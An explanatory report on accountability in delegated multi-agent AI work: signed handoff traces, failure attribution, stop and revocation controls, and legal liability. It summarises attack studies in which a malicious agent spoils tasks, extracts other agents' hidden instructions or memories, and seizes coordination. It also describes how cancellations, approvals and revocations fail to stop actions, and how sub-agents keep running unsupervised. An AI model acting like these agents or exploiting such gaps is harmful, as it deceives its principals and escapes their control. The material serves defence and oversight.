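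Vending-Bench Arena reveals misconduct among competing agents, whereas the firm's four agents work as a team. Anderson accepts that testing one agent might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour, but argues that it can't show how a larger group would develop. System cards also understate what developers know. Anthropic's researchers compared organisations with single agents and ran the experiments on conflicting tasks, but published both separately from the system cards.

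Even a thorough system card couldn't cover the permissions the firm grants, the tools it connects or the agents its suppliers run, because the card would describe only the model. The firm therefore has to run its own tests and repeat them when any of these changes. The firm also needs a record of every handoff. Without one, it may learn from a failed run that $25,000 went to the wrong account but not which of the four agents to fix.

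## Recording, attributing and stopping delegated work

The firm can easily keep such a record while it runs all four agents, because every handoff passes through its own systems. Once the work leaves the company, the firm can no longer see every handoff. Suppose the purchasing agent passes the laptop order to a broker's agent, which passes it to a supplier's agent, and the machines arrive with eight gigabytes of memory instead of 16. The firm's log shows that it sent the correct order, and the supplier's log shows that it received an order for eight gigabytes. The only record of the step in between is the broker's log, which the broker can edit.

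Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigation may fail to find the cause. The record may be incomplete, as it is here. It may be complete but too complicated for anyone to pick out the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. In that case, better records won't help, and an investigator can attribute the outcome only to all the participating agents together.

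One recommendation for filling gaps between organisations is for each participant to sign the log of its own agents' actions, so that others can detect later changes. A signature commits the participant to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true.

### One malicious agent in a chain

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage one agent can do when nobody sees the whole chain. They studied hop-by-hop delegation, in which no orchestrator plans the task and each agent does the part it can handle, then passes the rest to an agent of its choice.

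They attacked AgentNet, an existing system of this kind. Its agents worked in teams of four that ran on either GPT-6.1-Sol or Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model. Each task split the necessary facts among the agents, so none could solve it alone. They ran 20 tasks five times each and made one randomly chosen agent malicious. Without a malicious agent, the GPT-6.1-Sol teams solved 91% of the tasks and the Qwen teams 38%.

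| What the malicious agent did | Measure | GPT-6.1-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a false answer | Tasks spoiled | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrote the user's task | Tasks spoiled | 100% | 100% |
| Had another agent give a false answer | Tasks spoiled | 86% | 91% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | Tasks spoiled | 46% | 86% |
| Altered the list of completed work | Tasks spoiled | 43% | 56% |
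| Padded the task with extra text | Text read; running time | 7.7×; 1.3× | 1.5×; 1.4× |
| Declared itself the coordinator | Text read; running time | 5.8×; 2.7× | 4.1×; 3.2× |
| Always chose the least capable agent | Text read; running time | 3.7×; 2.7× | 1.6×; 2.3× |
| Asked another agent for its stored past tasks | Relevant tasks extracted | 94% | 55% |
| Asked another agent for its hidden instructions | Instructions extracted | 1% | 33% |

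The largest figures are worst cases from different attacks. Padding made GPT-6.1-Sol agents read 7.7 times as much text, which raises the bill, but lengthened the run by only 30%. The 3.2-fold increase in running time came from a different attack on the other model. The 94% figure applies to past tasks that the victim had retrieved as relevant to its current work, not to everything in its memory.

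All the figures also exclude runs in which the task never reached the malicious agent. An attacker that gave false answers received 71% of the tasks that GPT-6.1-Sol teams could otherwise solve, so it spoiled about 71% of them rather than all of them.

The attacks on cost and speed would be easy to miss because GPT-6.1-Sol teams still solved between 74% and 84% of the tasks during them. A user would usually get the right answer but pay more for it.

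### A signed record of each handoff

Laws and colleagues propose a protocol that produces a verified execution trace, a record of who delegated what to whom and what each agent returned. The protocol uses digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a message, and any change to the message changes the hash.

1. The user writes a request with a task number, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it, then signs it.
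2. Each agent that takes on the task writes a message containing its own result, the work that remains, the time and the name of the next agent. It repeats the task number, deadline and list, adds a hash of the previous message, and signs the whole message. It then sends the next agent this message and all the earlier ones.
3. Before starting work, the receiver checks the signatures and hashes. It confirms that both agents are on the list and that the task number, deadline and list match the user's original. It also checks that the deadline hasn't passed, that the step number is right and that it hasn't already accepted this step.
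4. The last agent signs the final result and returns it to the user with the complete trace.
5. If the user suspects a problem, an auditor examines the trace. Software checks every signature and link, and then a language model reads a summary of each step and names the agent it considers malicious.

Let m<sub>i</sub> be the message at step i and H(m<sub>i</sub>) its hash. Each message has the form

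m<sub>i</sub> = (task details, result, remaining work, H(m<sub>i−1</sub>))

If an attacker alters m<sub>i−1</sub>, its hash no longer matches the one inside m<sub>i</sub>. The attacker can't change m<sub>i</sub> to match, because that would require a new signature from the agent that wrote m<sub>i</sub>.

A receiver can check either the previous agent's signature alone or every signature in the trace. Laws and colleagues recommend checking every signature, because the cryptography adds negligible time to tasks that take GPT-6.1-Sol teams about 45 seconds.

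### A three-hop purchase with an altered request

Suppose the manager signs a request for 50 laptops, and the purchasing agent, the broker's agent and the supplier's agent may work on the request until Friday evening. The broker's agent plans to substitute cheaper machines.

| Message | From | To | Remaining work or result | Includes the hash of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m<sub>0</sub> | Manager | Purchasing agent | Buy 50 laptops with 16 GB | None |
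| m<sub>1</sub> | Purchasing agent | Broker's agent | Order 50 laptops with 16 GB | m<sub>0</sub> |
| m<sub>2</sub> | Broker's agent | Supplier's agent | Supply 50 laptops with 8 GB | m<sub>1</sub> |
| m<sub>3</sub> | Supplier's agent | Manager | Order confirmed | m<sub>2</sub> |

If the broker's agent changes "16" to "8" in its copy of the manager's request, the manager's signature becomes invalid and the hash in m<sub>1</sub> no longer matches, so the supplier's agent rejects the order. If the broker's agent instead writes a later deadline into m<sub>2</sub>, the supplier's agent notices that the deadline differs from the manager's and rejects the order. The broker's agent signed m<sub>2</sub>, so the auditor can blame that agent alone.

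In the table's example, the broker's agent uses a subtler method. It leaves the earlier messages intact but writes "8 GB" into its own description of the remaining work. All the receiver's checks succeed, because the protocol lets each agent decide what to pass on. The supplier ships the wrong machines, and only a later audit can show why. The firm is still better off than with separate logs, because the trace contains both the 16 GB order that the broker's agent received and the 8 GB order that it signed.

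A rejected message is harder to attribute. When the supplier's agent reports an invalid signature in the manager's request, the broker's agent may have sent an altered copy, or the supplier's agent may have damaged a correct copy to accuse the broker. The auditor cannot tell which happened, because the evidence is the same in both cases and nobody else saw the exchange. The purchasing agent is not a suspect, because an honest broker's agent would have rejected a request that arrived damaged.

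Laws and colleagues prove that two honest agents could not produce such a rejection, provided that messages between honest agents arrive unaltered. At least one of the two must therefore be malicious, and the auditor names both. When a task misses its deadline, the auditor likewise names the last agent known to have passed it on and the agent that should have received it. One incident isn't enough to tell which suspect is at fault, but if the broker's agent has broken links with five suppliers whose other links are sound, the broker's agent is the more likely culprit.

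The protocol reduces privacy because every agent receives all the earlier messages. If the manager's request included the firm's maximum price, the supplier's agent could read it. The trace contains only what agents tell one another. If the payment agent reports a payment it never made, its signature proves who made the claim, but the firm still needs a bank statement to check the claim.

### What the 98% attribution result means

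The auditor identified the malicious agent in 98% of attacks, averaged over 13 attack types. For four of those types, including rewriting the task and padding it with text, the receiving agent detected a broken link and the protocol named two suspects. Laws and colleagues count these as successes, but also report an average of 83% when naming two suspects gets half credit.

For the other nine types, a GPT-6.1-Sol auditor chose one agent and was right 97% of the time on average. It was least accurate, at 83%, on false intermediate results, where another agent usually gives the final answer.

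The test made the auditor's job easier than it would be in practice. Its instructions described what an attacker might want and stated that exactly one agent was malicious, so a random choice among four agents would have been right about a quarter of the time. None of the agents colluded. Two colluding agents might divide an attack so that neither looked responsible, and the auditor would still name only one. The traces came from attacks on an undefended system, so the attackers had not adapted to the auditor.

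Laws and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They instructed the auditor to name an agent even if none seemed malicious, so an audit of an honest run would always accuse an innocent agent. They intend the audit only for runs that a user already suspects. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, similarly defines attribution as a step that begins after somebody judges a run a failure.

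But a late or disappointing order doesn't prove an attack. Suppose the firm audits 100 suspicious orders, and a malicious agent caused 20 of them. The auditor would correctly name the culprit in about 19 of those 20, but it would accuse an innocent agent in each of the other 80, so about four in five accusations would be false. Before relying on such an auditor, the firm should let it answer "nobody" and measure how often it accuses an agent in runs known to be honest.

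Ordinary mistakes are probably harder to trace than attacks. In a 2025 study described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Zhang and others tested automated methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Laws and colleagues adapted that study's instructions for their own auditor, which found the malicious agent in 64% of cases across seven types of attack. Their own instructions raised this to 96%, so much of their success came from telling the auditor what to look for.

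*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, even if they blame different agents. When the research agent reports a price without tax and the negotiation agent doesn't ask about tax, either could have prevented the mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to people by role before anything goes wrong. The person in charge of payments would then answer for a bad payment even if no one could identify the agent that caused it.

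### Stop commands that don't stop everything

An audit may take place days after the damage, so the firm also needs to be able to stop work in progress. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six open-source agent frameworks, using scripted steps in place of a language model. In all six, some actions could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled.

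Approval controls have a related weakness. Five of the frameworks can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, a second action that the agent had started in parallel went ahead during the pause. While the manager considers whether to approve a deposit, for example, a parallel step might email the supplier to accept the offer, and refusing the deposit would not withdraw that acceptance.

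This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs in which live models chose the steps. Khan had written those tasks to make parallel actions possible. On a more natural benchmark, the models made one change at a time, and the problem arose only when a prompt injection caused it.

Other frameworks have similar limits. *Airlock* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages keep working after an operator cancels the work.

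Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action before it reaches the outside world. It holds actions while a decision is pending and rejects anything from a cancelled run. It blocked all the violations in his tests and added about a millisecond to each change. SoundGate works only if every action goes through it, so an agent with its own connection to the bank could bypass it.

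### Revoking authority during a task

When the work runs on several companies' systems, the firm has to revoke the agents' authority and get each system to enforce the revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message and receives an acknowledgement, and the recipient stores the message. Every gateway, meaning the software in front of a tool, then has to apply the revocation. Finally, someone has to confirm that no forbidden action took effect afterwards.

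One experiment tested a system in which two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, with the connection between one receiver and its gateways cut. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 later calls still took effect. Those 112 calls were the ones assigned to the disconnected gateways, so the result was identical in 30 repetitions on each of two sets of machines. The 50% failure rate therefore comes from the test's design and isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. But the experiment does show that a receiver can acknowledge a revocation while half the system continues to accept the old authority.

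Liu and colleagues recommend declaring a revocation complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and independent records, such as the bank's, contain no forbidden action during a set period. Even then, the conclusion covers only the listed gateways.

The firm also has to decide which agents should lose authority. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a payment agent and a translation agent, and the finance department has separately authorised the translation agent. If the manager withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, cancelling every agent below it would also interrupt finance's work. Cancelling only the firm's own agents would miss a helper that the broker started.

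*VERA* (2026) handles this by treating delegations as links in a network. If G is the network and e the withdrawn delegation, the agents to stop are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that had a valid chain of authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. The purchasing agent and the payment agent stop, but the translation agent continues because it still has finance's authorisation. It shouldn't use that authorisation to finish translating the cancelled order unless finance has separately permitted that work.

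The firm may want to act before it is sure anything is wrong. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. This would let the firm suspend payments by every agent below a suspicious one, then restore them without issuing new credentials.

### Short-lived credentials and active revocation

The firm can issue credentials that expire quickly and refuse to renew them, instead of sending a revocation. If a credential lasts for time L and the firm decides to stop at a random moment, the credential remains valid for another L/2 on average.

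Active revocation is faster when the message arrives. If delivery takes time d, and the message fails to reach a gateway with probability f, the average wait is about

(1 − f)d + fL/2

The table assumes a two-second delivery time and a 1% chance of failure.

| Method | Average time until authority ends | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour credentials | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Five-minute credentials | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
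| Revocation of credentials that never expire | 2 seconds if the message arrives | No limit |
| Revocation and one-hour credentials | 20 seconds | 1 hour |
| Revocation and five-minute credentials | 3.5 seconds | 5 minutes |

Revocation and expiry work best together, because revocation shortens the usual delay and expiry limits the longest one. Shorter credential lifetimes create more traffic and make agents depend more on the renewal service. For 40 agents working eight hours a day, five-minute credentials require 3,840 renewals a day, compared with 320 for one-hour credentials. With five-minute credentials, if the renewal service fails for more than five minutes, all the honest agents stop too.

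### Work that outlives its supervisor

Some delegated work continues after the agent's credential ends. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that places a message in another company's queue and makes a reservation there. The controlling software then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has ended. The other company has already accepted the message, so its worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent don't prevent this, because both treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the work stops.

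Zhu and Wang propose retiring the old authority and requiring every provider to install a fence, a check that rejects any action that depends on the retired authority at the point where it would take effect. Each provider also accounts for the work it had already accepted or passed on. The firm then learns that the work has stopped, that it hasn't, or that nobody can tell. If a provider offers no way to inspect or block its queue, the result is always that nobody can tell, however long the firm waits.

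In the tests, a scheduled action still took effect after cancellation alone and after the firm retired the authority without a fence. Adding a fence blocked the action. All 17 scripted cases turned out as predicted, but the tests involved no real providers.

Sub-agents can keep running after their supervisor stops. If a purchasing agent crashes, its research agent may continue to search and spend money with nobody reading the results. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator passes a stop signal to every sub-agent it has started. A crashed orchestrator can't send that signal, so they also suggest limiting each agent's lifespan, the number of sub-agents and their use of resources.

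Another option is to give sub-agents a credential that expires unless the supervisor regularly renews it. They then lose their authority when the supervisor stops responding, although a short network fault could also interrupt their work.

### Undoing completed actions

None of these methods reverses an action that has already taken effect. The firm may be able to cancel an order or get a refund, but it can't make a supplier forget the firm's maximum price. Zhu and Wang state that their design does not guarantee reversal.

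Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, during which either side can withdraw before a deal becomes final. Both agents would first issue a structured statement of the terms for their principals to review. In their server purchase, this would have given the manager time to catch a deal that exceeded the corrected $10,000 limit. But the supplier would have to reserve stock for a buyer that might withdraw.

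Restarting interrupted work can cause further damage. Khan found that the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph could repeat a completed action when a run resumed after an approval. A payment agent that sent a deposit just before the pause might send it twice. Giving each payment a unique number lets the bank or a gate recognise and refuse the duplicate.

### Who answers for a delegate's act

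An AI agent can't pay compensation, so legal responsibility falls on a person or company. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

The user can still be bound by the program's deals. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the purchasing agent accepts a $45,000 offer within its limits, the firm probably has to pay. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

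The legal position is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority. A supplier could argue under the doctrine of apparent authority that the agent appeared to have permission, but courts developed that doctrine for human agents. A signed delegation with a visible limit would weaken the supplier's argument.

In 2017, trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore made several trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal was a breach of contract. A marketplace that undoes agents' deals without a clear contractual right to do so runs the same risk. The court also had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, and it considered what the programmer knew because the programs followed fixed rules. A language model doesn't follow fixed rules in that way, so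 it is uncertain whose knowledge would matter if two negotiating agents agreed on an absurd price.

Contracts largely determine who bears the loss along a delegation chain. If the firm hired the broker to obtain the laptops, it would normally claim against the broker, which could then claim against the supplier. A claim against the developer of the agent's model may be worth little if the terms of service cap the developer's liability. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, wouldn't help the firm, because only individuals can claim under them.

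Technical attribution doesn't settle legal responsibility. Laws and colleagues count a hijacked agent as malicious, so their auditor would correctly name a broker's agent that had followed a planted instruction. But whether the broker must pay could depend on what its contract required and whether it had taken reasonable precautions. A broken link leaves even more room for dispute, since the trace implicates two companies, one of which may be innocent.

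A marketplace can allocate liability for such cases in advance through the agreement its members accept. The agreement might split the loss equally between the two companies unless one produces further evidence. An innocent company would sometimes pay for half of another's fraud, but both would have a reason to keep better records. On the open web, the firm has no such agreement and may not know which company to sue.
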